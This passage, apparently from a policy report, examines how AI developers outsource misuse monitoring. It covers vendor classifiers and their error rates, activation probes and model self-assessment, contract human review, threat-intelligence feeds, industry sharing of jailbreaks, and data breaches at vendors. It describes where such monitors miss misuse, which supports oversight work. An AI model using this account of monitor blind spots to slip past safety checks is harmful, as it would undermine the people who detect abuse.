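Every service missed more of the implicit hate, and no service had the lowest rates of both missed hate and false flags. Some of the mistakes came from where the thresholds were set. On a third collection, of largely machine-written implicit hate, Perspective missed 75 percent of the hateful statements and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the harmless ones. Yet it scored a hateful statement above a harmless one about 83 percent of the time. A lower threshold would have caught many more hateful statements, and the auditors recommend that vendors give clients better guidance on setting one.

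Other mistakes came from words that the models had learned to associate with hate. The auditors swapped the name of one group for another in neutral sentences and measured how much each word contributed to the score. Just mentioning a group, for example with the word "black", often raised the score. The services tended to flag replies that argue against hate, reclaimed slurs, and content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. In one collection of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385.

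Three of the five audited services did not disclose the date of their model. When the auditors repeated their first two experiments about three months later, however, the results were consistent, so any unannounced updates in that period did not cause trouble.

These figures are now old. OpenAI's current service uses a newer family of models, and OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* dates the first of them to September 2024, the month after the audit ended. Hate speech is also a different problem from scams or malware, but the reliance on surface features probably carries over. A classifier that treats security vocabulary as a sign of attack will flag the people who defend networks. When Kramár and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge prompts, it wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of ordinary prompts but 14 percent of harmless prompts about cybersecurity.

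The audit's error rates should carry over to an AI service better than its share of correct flags, which depended on an even split between hateful and harmless text. Amazon's false positive rate of 7.5 percent was among the better ones in the audit. At that rate, a service with 100 million harmless conversations a day would wrongly flag 7.5 million of them.

### What a developer's own classifier can read

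A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, that encode information about the text so far. A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations, so it reuses computation the developer's model has already done. An outside service receives only the text and has to process it from the beginning with its own model.

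A probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A probe that reads all the model's layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

A developer could send the activations to a vendor, but in the Gemma example they amount to about 188,000 numbers per token. At two bytes each, that is 377 kilobytes for a token whose text takes up a few bytes. The activations would also reveal a good deal about the developer's model. A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so the vendor would need a new one for each client and each new model. Vendors can build probes more easily when a model's weights are public. Alfano and colleagues cite monitors that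 Goodfire, an interpretability company, built for the open-weight model Kimi K3.

Anthropic's system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It uses a probe to read every exchange and passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate classifier, a specially trained version of its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores. When Anthropic ran the system alongside real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, it flagged 0.05 percent of queries for refusal, compared with the 0.38 percent refused by an earlier version described in 2025. It used 3.5 percent as much computing power as the previous generation of classifiers.

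The 0.05 percent refusal rate includes both correct and mistaken refusals, and it doesn't measure the miss rate, which is how often misuse gets through. The closest thing to a miss rate comes from testers who tried to get past the system and found one serious weakness in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary short prompts and 6.7 percent of harmless cybersecurity prompts, and it missed 8.6 percent of short attack prompts. Flash, reading the same prompts as text, also missed 8.6 percent of the attacks, but it cost more than 10,000 times as much to run. Using the probe for clear cases and Flash for the roughly 8 percent that were uncertain gave the best results, with a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margin of error was wide. Google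 now uses such probes in Gemini products.

In-house classifiers also fail on unfamiliar material. One of Google's designs, trained on short prompts, wrongly flagged 1 percent of short harmless prompts and 82 percent of very long ones. A developer that builds its own classifier has to find such failures itself, without a vendor's experience with other clients.

Reflection's probe did better than one text classifier on long agent sessions, but another text classifier did better on single requests at low false positive rates. In the long sessions, the probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages, compared with 72.7 percent for Kimi K3 used as a text classifier, with both set to flag at most 5 percent of harmless sessions. On single requests, the probe at a stricter threshold caught 68 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the other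 text classifier, caught 53 percent but wrongly flagged only 0.13 percent.

At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, that difference in false positives matters more than the difference in misses. On 100 million requests, the probe would wrongly flag 2 million and DeepSeek 130,000. Reflection's text classifiers were general-purpose models given a written policy, so the comparison doesn't show how well a vendor's specialised classifier would have done.

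A developer can also have the model itself check for misuse. Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses asking it to assess whether the conversation was harmful. This takes little extra compute because the model still has the conversation in memory. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) reports that on Claude Fable 5, the method caught 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1 percent. These figures don't account for misuse that both methods missed. But since June 2026, self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not.

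Bought classifiers can still be useful to a developer with access to its model's activations. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe on a model's activations and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, and that averaging the probe with the separate classifier worked better than using either alone. A vendor's text classifier might complement a probe in the same way, though Anthropic tested only its own classifiers.

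Companies that build on someone else's model through an API cannot read its activations. They can buy a text classifier or rely on the monitoring that the model's developer or host provides, but with the second option they have no say over the threshold for flagging misuse.

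## Outsourced human review

A classifier's flag marks only suspected misuse, so someone usually has to read the conversation before the developer acts on it. TaskUs and Accenture do some of this reading for OpenAI. OpenAI has not published its contracts with them, but social media companies have bought the same service for years, and their arrangements tend to have the same parts.

### How a review contract works

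Suppose a classifier flags one of the swindler's messages, a polite note saying that a payment to a named bank is overdue. The message goes into the review queue, and a reviewer at the vendor opens it in a tool that shows perhaps a few lines around it.

The reviewer follows written guidelines that turn the developer's policy into steps. For example, if the policy forbids helping people commit fraud, the reviewer might have to check whether the message names a real company, whether it asks for money or login details, and whether the user has admitted having no connection to the company. The reviewer then chooses a label, such as "violates" or "harmless", and opens the next item.

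The contract usually sets a target for average handle time, the average time a reviewer takes over each decision. A quality team, often the vendor's own, rechecks a sample of decisions. Reviewers who are unsure can escalate an item to a senior colleague, who can pass it to the developer's staff. Reviewers' labels should go to the people who train the classifier, and complaints about the guidelines should go to the people who wrote them.

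### What gets lost between the steps

The steps in this example are not enough to distinguish the scammer from a bank employee drafting a genuine reminder, because both messages name a real bank and ask for money, and neither user has said they intend fraud.

*Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes how such gaps arise. Blackwell, a researcher who has also worked at Meta and Twitter, ran six online workshops in June and July 2022 with 33 people who worked on or studied content moderation. Participants listed the obstacles to moderating well at scale, mapped the current process, and then redesigned it as if there were no constraints. Nine had been moderators themselves, some as volunteers, but people who review for vendors were largely absent, partly because taking part would have been risky for them. The workshops therefore mostly show how clients and outside experts see outsourcing.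 They also took place before ChatGPT existed.

One participant described a "gap between policy and protocol". A policy sets out what a company considers harmful, but a large team can apply it consistently only as a series of steps, and those steps may not match what the company intended.

Reviewers also lack context. Participants said that even a good policy can be hard to apply when the reviewer cannot see the material around an item, and Blackwell adds that spending longer on an ambiguous case can hurt a moderator's performance figures. This is probably a bigger problem for AI than for social media, where posts are usually short. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer reads 500 words in two minutes, but a chatbot conversation can run to many thousands. A user who asks about poisons may have explained much earlier that the question is for a novel.

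A reviewer who has seen ten of these payment reminders in a week may start to suspect that the guidelines are wrong. The quality check normally measures agreement with the guidelines, so it discourages the reviewer from acting on that suspicion. If the reviewer ignores the steps and correctly labels the scammer's message a violation, the vendor records an error.

Moderators also find it difficult to complain. One participant in Blackwell's workshops said that moderators notice all the trends but don't feel they have a voice. Another participant, Sarah T. Roberts, a scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, who studies commercial moderation, had the impression on visits to vendors that employees did not feel free to speak, perhaps because of pressure from management. Each moderator also saw so little of the process that they might not understand toolmakers' questions.

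Clients may also give reviewers' feedback little attention. Anne Disabato, a former product manager at Facebook and Twitter, said that working with the outsourcing sites at Facebook was gruelling and essential, but performance reviews rewarded new features instead. A reviewer's observation may therefore have to pass through a supervisor, an account manager and a client employee with other priorities before it reaches anyone who can change the classifier.

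### How many reviewers the flags require

The classifier in the earlier example checked 100 million conversations a day and produced about 100,000 flags, of which 950 were real misuse. Reviewing all the flags at two minutes each would take about 3,400 hours a day. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on decisions gets through 180 flags, so the developer would need about 560 reviewers at work every day. If each reviewer works five days a week, the vendor would have to employ nearly 800 people, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

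Each reviewer would see fewer than two real cases a day, which makes careless work hard to spot. Someone who labelled every flag harmless would be right 99 percent of the time. If a supervisor rechecked a random nine of that person's 180 daily decisions, the sample would include a real case only about once every 12 working days.

Having a stronger model read the flags first, as Microsoft does, greatly reduces the reviewers' workload. In the earlier example, the second check would leave 1,855 flags for people to read. These are likely to be the harder cases, so the table also shows the workload if each takes ten minutes.

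| Arrangement | Flags that people read per day | Hours per day | Reviewers at work | Real cases per reviewer per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People read every flag, two minutes each | 100,949 | 3,365 | 561 | 1.7 |
| Model reads first, then people take two minutes each | 1,855 | 62 | 10 | 83 |
| Model reads first, then people take ten minutes each | 1,855 | 309 | 52 | 17 |

A first pass by a model is likely to be cheap. If a flagged conversation averages 5,000 tokens and a model costs $3 per million tokens, reading all the flags would cost about $1,500 a day, or less than $3 for each of the 561 reviewers in the first row. PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026) cautions that running AI at scale does not automatically cost less than employing reviewers, but its examples are Microsoft and Uber overspending on AI tools for their own staff.

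The harder problem is finding the 95 real cases a day that the model would miss, which would be among about 99,000 dismissed flags. Reading a random 1 percent of those flags would take five or six reviewers, who would find about one real case a day. A few months of this would be enough to estimate how much misuse the model misses, but most of that misuse would still go undetected.

Each remaining reviewer would also see roughly ten to fifty times as much harmful content. This may only be draining if the classifier looks for scams, but if it looks for child sexual abuse, the reviewers will need far more protection than their predecessors did.

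### How often reviewers are right

There is little public data on the accuracy of contract reviewers. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook's review teams, which included many contractors, made the wrong call in more than 10% of cases, depending on the type of content.

An error rate like that would do serious harm in a queue of mostly harmless conversations. Suppose reviewers misjudge one flag in ten, whether or not it is real misuse. If they read all 100,949 flags, they would correctly uphold 855 and wrongly uphold about 10,000, so more than nine in ten of the resulting penalties would fall on innocent users. If a model screens the flags first, reviewers would correctly uphold about 770 and wrongly uphold 100. This improvement depends on reviewers and the model making different mistakes, but a tired reviewer may well misjudge the same harmless conversations that the model does.

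Meta (2026) announced in March that in early tests its newer AI systems had caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, gives smaller gains for content policies generally, with Meta's language models making 13 percent fewer errors than people and catching 10 percent more violations.

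These percentages are relative, so they do not measure how accurate the reviewers were. Making 13 percent fewer errors would lower a 10 percent error rate to 8.7 percent, or a 2 percent rate to about 1.7 percent. Meta also ran the tests itself and stands to gain from the result. The Financial Times reported that the company expects to save billions of dollars a year, although Meta disputes that cost is the motive.

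Accuracy figures from social media probably overstate how accurate the same reviewers would be on AI conversations. When a moderator wrongly leaves up a post, other people see it and some of them report it. Hardly anyone but the user sees a chat with an AI model, so wrongly dismissed flags tend to go uncorrected. AI conversations are also longer, and the guidelines for reviewing them have had less time to improve.

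### The case for vendors

Developers have good reasons to hire vendors despite these problems. Staffing one review desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week. If each reviewer spends 30 hours a week on decisions, the desk needs five or six people, and covering ten languages with one desk each takes 56. A small developer with a dozen urgent flags a night can afford this coverage only by sharing a vendor's night shift with other clients.

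Vendors can also supply extra people at short notice. PwC expects demand to spike when companies launch products, harmful events break out or adversaries change their methods. A vendor can move reviewers from a quieter client, though they will not know the new client's guidelines well and will probably apply them literally.

Coverage also depends on where the vendor's offices are. One participant in Blackwell's workshops recalled a hurricane that cut off power in the Philippines, so that no reviewers there could work.

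In principle, vendors should be better at looking after people who read disturbing material. A company with thousands of reviewers can employ counsellors and rotate people away from the worst queues, while a startup with three reviewers has too few people to rotate. The industry's record is poor, though. Participants in the workshops described low wages, strict quotas and missing benefits. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) cites a 2023 Time magazine investigation that found Kenyan contractors earned less than $2 an hour for labelling extreme content used to train an earlier ChatGPT model. According to Platformer's *The content moderation problem that isn't going away*, Cognizant and later Sama left content moderation, and nobody has a good answer to the workers' suffering.

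Conditions like these had already led New York University's Stern School of Business to publish a call in 2020 for the large social networks to end outsourcing and employ their moderators directly. Roberts took the same view in Blackwell's workshops and wanted companies to pay moderators for what Roberts considers highly skilled work. Direct employment would make it easier for reviewers to question a rule and for policy staff to hear them. Reviewers would still face time targets and the strain of the material, and small developers would lose the shared night shift.

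### Meta's move from vendors to AI

Meta is cutting back its outsourcing but replacing much of the work with AI. In March 2026, the company said it would rely less on vendors over the next few years and would introduce AI systems where they consistently outperformed existing methods. In June, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was already doing half of Meta's content review. According to The Decoder's summary, the target is above 90 percent by the end of the year for some types of content.

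Covalen, a Dublin firm that moderates content and trains AI for Meta, announced 300 redundancies in late 2025 and put about 700 more jobs at risk in spring 2026, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks working conditions. Staff held a one-day strike in May, and RTÉ's *Covalen workers protest at Meta's HQ in Dublin* describes a protest that month over redundancy payments.

Such losses also have causes other than AI. Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025, before Meta announced its plan, because its contract with Meta had ended. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that a minority union has asked a court to cancel the layoffs, which the union calls retaliation against workers who had exercised their rights. Israel (2026) found in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* that platforms were also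 moving some of the work elsewhere.

Meta's results weaken parts of the vendors' case. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can add capacity in any of them as needed. But covering a language is easier than judging content in it well. The multilingual classifiers covered Polish and still did badly on Polish prompts.

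AI systems may be better than people at using context. In one of Meta's tests, AI prevented an account takeover by connecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which would look harmless to a reviewer. Meta's systems also found about 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. A system that can read an account's whole history might likewise catch the swindler after a few reminders.

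According to The Decoder, one Meta insider said that Meta's moderation models still remove or hide harmless posts and that the company has too little oversight for such a fast rollout. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta trained the models partly on past appeal decisions by the reviewers they are replacing. The models may therefore have learned some of the reviewers' mistakes, and as reviewers leave, fewer people will be labelling new slang and scams. Meta plans to keep experts to train and evaluate the systems.

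People at Meta will also keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. But they never see the flags that a model closes as harmless, so this protects less than it seems to.

AI developers are well placed to follow Meta in cutting back on outside reviewers, since they have strong models of their own. Yet OpenAI has widened its use of outside reviewers. Both choices could make sense if models handle the routine flags and OpenAI's growing number of users produces more of the difficult ones, but OpenAI has published nothing that shows whether this is the reason.

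### Reviewers who use AI themselves

A developer that pays for human judgement may receive AI output instead. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media in September that contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. They were helping to improve the models, for example by rating and criticising ChatGPT's answers, rather than reviewing misuse.

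Cox obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. All three said the rules forbade using AI, and two said people had been dismissed for it. One said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught, but nobody has published a count. Two of the three worked for Mercor, a company that hires experts to train AI. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts prohibit using AI and that it immediately removes anyone confirmed to have done so.

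The problem could still arise in misuse review, which is also repetitive, outsourced and done under time pressure. A reviewer could paste a long conversation into a chatbot and copy its verdict, which would also send the user's conversation to another service. Secured workstations like Microsoft's make this harder, though a reviewer could still photograph the screen.

Cheating would be harder to detect in misuse review than in training work. OpenAI contractors who check other contractors' work are not allowed to use AI-detection software, which is described as unreliable in their instructions. They look for repeated words, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast work. A misuse reviewer often leaves only a label, so there is no text to check for repeated words or punctuation, and a vendor with a time target may mistake fast work for good work.

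If a vendor's reviewer used a chatbot to make the decision, the developer would believe that a person had checked its model's decision when another model, or even the same one, had done so. If the developer trained its next classifier on those labels, the classifier would learn to imitate a chatbot.

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies and admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. In a queue where 99 percent of the flags are harmless, a reviewer who had stopped reading could mark every flag harmless with little risk of discovery. If a model filtered the queue first, nearly half of the remaining flags would be real, and a supervisor would find about four errors in the first nine of that reviewer's decisions they rechecked.

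## Purchased threat intelligence

Classifiers and reviewers can assess what a user types into a model but not what the user does with the answer. If a scammer uses a chatbot to write payment reminders, for example, the developer sees the reminders, the phone company sees the texts going out, and the victims' banks see the money leaving. Threat intelligence gives the developer some of this outside information. Specialist vendors sell it, and other companies, researchers and governments often share it for free.

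### What vendors sell

The simplest product is a feed of indicators, a machine-readable list of internet addresses, website domains and file fingerprints seen in attacks. An AI developer would get more use from the phone numbers, email addresses and payment cards that malicious actors use to open accounts. Vendors also write reports on particular groups, covering their aims, methods and likely sponsors.

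Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 14 security professionals in the Netherlands and Japan whose organisations paid for intelligence for their paper *A different cup of TI?*. More than half also bought analysts' time, typically the right to ask about ten questions a year. A few received custom alerts, for example when someone registered a domain resembling their own or when their passwords turned up in stolen data. An AI developer could receive similar alerts when hijacked accounts or a new jailbreak are for sale on a closed forum. A team leader at one bank said that its vendors could buy things from criminals on the dark web, which the bank could not do itself.

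Leading vendors charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year, and services that mainly combine other people's data charged $30,000 to $100,000. Prices were negotiable, and one customer got a quote cut to a tenth of the original amount.

Free intelligence can arrive sooner than purchased intelligence. Other companies in the sector often told a team leader at an oil and gas company about threats before the paid vendors did. But a contact at another company may send only a list of addresses, without a vendor's explanation of what they mean. All 14 customers valued that explanation.

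### From a tip to an investigation

If a phone company sends the developer the text of a fake bank message and the numbers that sent it, investigators can search stored conversations for the text and account records for the numbers. Some matches will be innocent, because people who receive a suspicious message may paste it into a chatbot to ask whether it is genuine. Investigators have to check whether the user asked the model to write the message or to explain it.

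Investigators can then look for other accounts with the same payment card, device or unusual instructions. Banning the whole group at once gives its members less warning than banning them one by one. Investigators can send any new phone numbers or domains back to the phone company.

IP addresses are weaker evidence. OpenAI does not offer its models in China or Russia, and operators there have used VPNs, which replace a user's visible address with one that many customers share. Searching for such an address could return thousands of harmless users.

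The search also works only if the developer still has the conversations. If a service deletes them after 30 days, the developer can check a tip that arrives six weeks after a conversation only against account records.

### Where OpenAI's cases began

Two of OpenAI's published cases began with a lead from a named outside source. In one of them, described in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), Meta pointed OpenAI to a ChatGPT account, probably Russian, that was writing articles and posts about African politics. Some of the posts appeared on Facebook pages posing as African news outlets, and Meta banned those pages. OpenAI's records contained details that Meta was unlikely to know, such as instructions in Russian that the user attributed to a manager.

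The other lead came from WhatsApp, which Meta owns. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how the lead exposed a network in Cambodia that ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated the police. The conversations also contained records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, which suggested that some of the scammers were victims of trafficking. OpenAI banned the accounts and passed indicators to industry partners and the authorities.

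Other cases seem to have begun with OpenAI's own data, although its reports may omit outside tips. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. Later that month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI searched the internet for a hashtag mentioned in the report and found matching posts. Its models did not appear to have written them, so searching its logs for their text would have found nothing.

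A developer's records can also reveal who is behind an organisation. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026), operators used ChatGPT to write internal reports about wages, hiring and firing at a supposed Latin American think tank. OpenAI concluded from these reports that a Russian group probably controlled the think tank, apparently without the knowledge of its local employees.

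But a developer may see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traces ChatGPT-written posts to a self-described institute in Israel. The articles on the institute's website did not come from OpenAI's models, and 34 of the 36 that OpenAI checked were copies of work published elsewhere. OpenAI could not determine how the operators in Russia were connected to the people in Israel who seemed to represent the institute. Actors also use models from more than one AI company. For example, the user identified through Meta's lead had asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini.

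None of these reports credits a paid vendor with starting an investigation. Vendors may have contributed without credit, but the public evidence that tips are valuable comes from companies sharing them with each other for free.

### How much of the threat a feed covers

Vendors' licences forbid customers from sharing feeds with researchers, which makes coverage hard to study. Bouwman and colleagues gained access to the feeds of two leading vendors because one of them was an intern at an organisation that subscribed to both. The data covered 2013 to 2018 and contained about 420,000 indicators.

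Two threat intelligence vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups, but their indicators for those groups hardly overlapped. On average, they had 2.8 percent of IP addresses, 4.0 percent of domains and 2.5 percent of malware fingerprints in common. When an indicator appeared in both feeds, one vendor listed it more than a month after the other, on average. Fewer than 1 percent of either vendor's indicators appeared on four large free lists.

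A method that ecologists use to count animals can turn an overlap into an estimate of the total. If one feed has n1 items, another has n2, and m items appear in both, the estimated total is

N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose one threat feed lists 1,000 items, another lists 800, and 40 appear in both. The second feed then contains 4 percent of the first feed's items. If it also contains 4 percent of all other items, its 800 items are 4 percent of the total, so the total is about 20,000. Together the two feeds list 1,760 different items, or about 9 percent of that total.

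In one five-month comparison, two vendors had 44 indicators in common, which were 13 percent of the smaller feed and 1.3 percent of the larger. The feeds therefore held about 340 and 3,400 indicators. If the vendors collected independently, this overlap implies that about 26,000 indicators existed in total, of which the two vendors together had 14 percent.

The method assumes that an item's presence in one feed doesn't change its chance of being in the other. The next table shows what happens to the invented example when that assumption fails and the true total is still 20,000.

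| How the vendors work | Items in both feeds | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with the same chance of finding each item | 40 | 20,000 |
| One copies many items from the other | 200 | 4,000 |
| They watch different regions or leave out each other's items | 4 | 200,000 |

Coverage looks far better than it is when vendors copy each other's items, and far worse when they avoid them. Wrong entries also distort the estimate. If a quarter of each feed were errors and all 40 shared items were genuine, the estimate for real threats would be 750 × 600 / 40, or 11,250.

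The figure of 26,000 may well be too high, because vendors watch their own clients' networks and those clients differ. Together, the two feeds contained about 3,700 distinct items, so if the entries were genuine, the smaller feed covered at most 9 percent of the threats. This weaker conclusion doesn't assume that the feeds are independent.

The study covered only two vendors and one customer's subscriptions, and it relied on an outside researcher's list to match the different names the vendors used for the same groups. *Reading the Tea leaves* (2019), an earlier comparison of public and commercial feeds, also found significant limitations. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on leading paid feeds since. *Helping hands*, a later study of a free sharing community by Bouwman and Le Pochat, found that existing abuse-detection systems had already detected 58.4 percent of the domains on the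 community's blocklist, but only 25.1 percent of those related to COVID-19. Sharing may therefore be most useful against new threats, which include much AI misuse.

These percentages may not carry over to AI, because the feeds listed hackers' tools, not chatbot accounts. A developer can test a feed by counting how many of the accounts it banned last year were in the feed before the ban. If 6 of 200 banned accounts were in the feed, it would have caught 3 percent of them. This test doesn't measure misuse that the developer missed.

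One bank in the study tested four vendors by asking what they knew about an advanced attacker it was dealing with. One knew nothing and three offered theories, but the bank's own observations showed that one of the theories was completely wrong. After a few more such tests, the bank hired the two vendors that had been right.

### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

AI developers also exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a US congressional subcommittee in June that its six member firms were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025.

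Under the agreement, members can share weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, and attempts to break into or manipulate models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). They can also share information about capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and details of security vulnerabilities, but the Forum has not published how much they share.

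The bank swindler would probably fall outside this agreement, since writing polite payment reminders requires neither a jailbreak nor a dangerous capability. The Forum defends the narrow scope by arguing that broad sharing overwhelms participants with information that lacks context. It also warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties or triggers a legal duty to report. These are good reasons, but they leave everyday scams and influence campaigns to direct contacts between companies, such as Meta's with OpenAI. An actor who switches from ChatGPT to Grok or Mistral's models also moves to a developer outside the agreement, although the Forum plans to include other developers.

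Companies share information more readily when they are the victims. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet announced that they would use the Forum to exchange information on Chinese efforts to steal their proprietary information, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). Each company gains from stopping this theft, whereas a warning about the swindler mostly helps other people.

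### When a bought report is wrong

Outdated indicators can lead a developer to ban innocent people. Phone numbers get reassigned, so banning every account linked to a listed number may ban the new owner. An error in a shared list can reach every subscriber. Attributing activity to a group is even less certain. Vendors give the same group different names, so a developer with two reports may think they describe two groups. If one vendor repeats another's guess, the developer may mistake it for independent confirmation.

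These mistakes are hard to find because vendors hide their methods to keep attackers from learning how they were caught. As a result, the buyer cannot tell whether a claim rests on evidence such as a seized server or only on a guess. Buyers can still ask how an item got onto the list. The head of security operations at one internet provider decided how far to trust a vendor based on its ability to answer.

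Vendors also have a commercial reason to make threats sound dramatic. Bouwman and colleagues describe marketing that presents the work as a battle between good and evil, though they did not measure whether the reports exaggerate. But vendors have a reason to keep their feeds short, because the interviewees disliked false alarms, which waste analysts' time, and worried much less about missed threats. A vendor can therefore please its customers with alarming reports and a short feed, neither of which would show them the threats the vendor had missed.

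In-house reports are not neutral either. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese campaigns against American data centres and against OpenAI itself. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest of six impact categories and found that most posts had little or no visible engagement, but still argued that the campaigns should raise concerns. OpenAI depends on such data centres, so it has an interest in how the public sees people who criticise them.

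The bank could tell which vendor was wrong only because its own staff had watched the attacker. A team leader at a bank estimated that an intelligence team of six or seven people costs €1 million to €1.5 million a year, including tools, while a single feed costs €115,000 to €135,000. A developer that buys feeds instead of hiring a team saves most of that money but may have no way to choose among three vendors' theories.

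Outside intelligence is still worth having because some facts never reach the developer. OpenAI could not confirm how much money the Cambodian scammers took or, in another case, whether suspicious recruitment emails written with ChatGPT had ever been sent. Platforms such as WhatsApp are better placed to see contact with victims, and they may share what they know for free. Paid vendors are more useful for information about criminal forums, where no cooperating platform can share warnings.

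Small developers probably need vendors most, since Meta is less likely to warn a ten-person startup about a threat than to warn OpenAI. Small developers are also the least likely to employ anyone who can check what the vendor tells them.

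## Vendor access to user data and models

A developer that outsources misuse monitoring has to give the vendor unusually sensitive material. Review contractors see conversations that a classifier flagged because they seemed to involve abuse, weapons, self-harm or crime. Most of these conversations may be harmless, but in some a user might be describing an assault or asking about an overdose.

What a thief could gain depends on the vendor's job. The table shows the access each kind of vendor is likely to need, though contracts differ.

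| Vendor | What it may hold | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Review contractor | Flagged conversations and review guidelines | Blackmail users, or word requests to get round the guidelines |
| Review software platform | The whole queue and the reviewers' decisions | The same, with many reviewers' cases at once |
| Classifier provider | Every message the client sends for scoring | Read ordinary users' conversations |
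| Identity checker | Passports, selfies and device details | Open accounts in other people's names |
| Fraud checker | Device and payment records, and the scoring rules | Learn which warning signs to avoid |
| Threat intelligence firm | Accounts that the developer is investigating | Warn the people behind them |
| Safety tester | Access to restricted models, and jailbreaks that work | Use a model that the developer withheld as too dangerous |

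Some vendors can do their work without storing much user data. OpenAI, for example, does not retain the text that other companies send to its free moderation service, so someone who broke in later would find no old messages.

### The Coinbase theft

TaskUs, which reviews content for OpenAI, also handled customer support for the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Criminals bribed support workers, including some at a TaskUs office in Indore, India, to copy customers' records. They then posed as Coinbase staff and tricked customers into handing over money. Weiss and Roberts (2025), in *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach*, report that the thieves took data on more than 69,000 customers and that Coinbase expected to lose between $180 million and $400 million. The thieves did not get passwords or private keys, according to Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025).

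Five former TaskUs employees told Reuters that a worker was caught photographing her screen with her own phone, according to Claims Journal's *Sources Say Coinbase Breach Linked to Customer Data Leak in India* (2025). TaskUs told its client, Coinbase, immediately, which a person familiar with the matter said was in January 2025. Coinbase disclosed the breach in May and said it had understood that the incident was part of a wider campaign only when it received an extortion demand that month.

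The scale of the theft at TaskUs is in dispute. A class-action complaint against the company, described in *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025), alleges that the thefts began in September 2024, that team leaders took part, and that one worker's phone held data on more than 10,000 customers. TaskUs calls the allegations "entirely without merit". It says it found only two thieves and that the criminals also targeted Coinbase's own employees and other contractors. Coinbase dates the theft to December 2024 and has ended its relationship with TaskUs.

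According to the complaint, the criminals paid $200 a picture. A source told Weiss and Roberts that TaskUs workers in India earned $500 to $700 a month, so one picture was worth more than a week's pay. The complaint also alleges that one worker sometimes took 200 pictures in a day, which would have brought in $40,000, or roughly five to seven years' wages.

These reports concern Coinbase's customers, not OpenAI's users. A content reviewer would be a less convenient accomplice than a support agent, because an agent can look up a particular customer while a reviewer normally sees only the items in their queue. But a flagged conversation could be more useful for blackmail than an account record, and review contractors also tend to pay low wages.

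### Identity documents at Discord and Persona

In October 2025, the chat service Discord announced that hackers had stolen photos of users' government IDs. Discord said about 70,000 users were affected, while the hackers claimed to have more than 2 million photos (SecurityWeek, *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*). Discord blamed 5CA, an outside support company (Gioino, 2026, *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*). 5CA replied that the incident happened outside its systems, possibly through human error, and that it had handled no government documents for Discord (Engadget, *The company Discord blamed for its recent breach says it wasn't hacked*).

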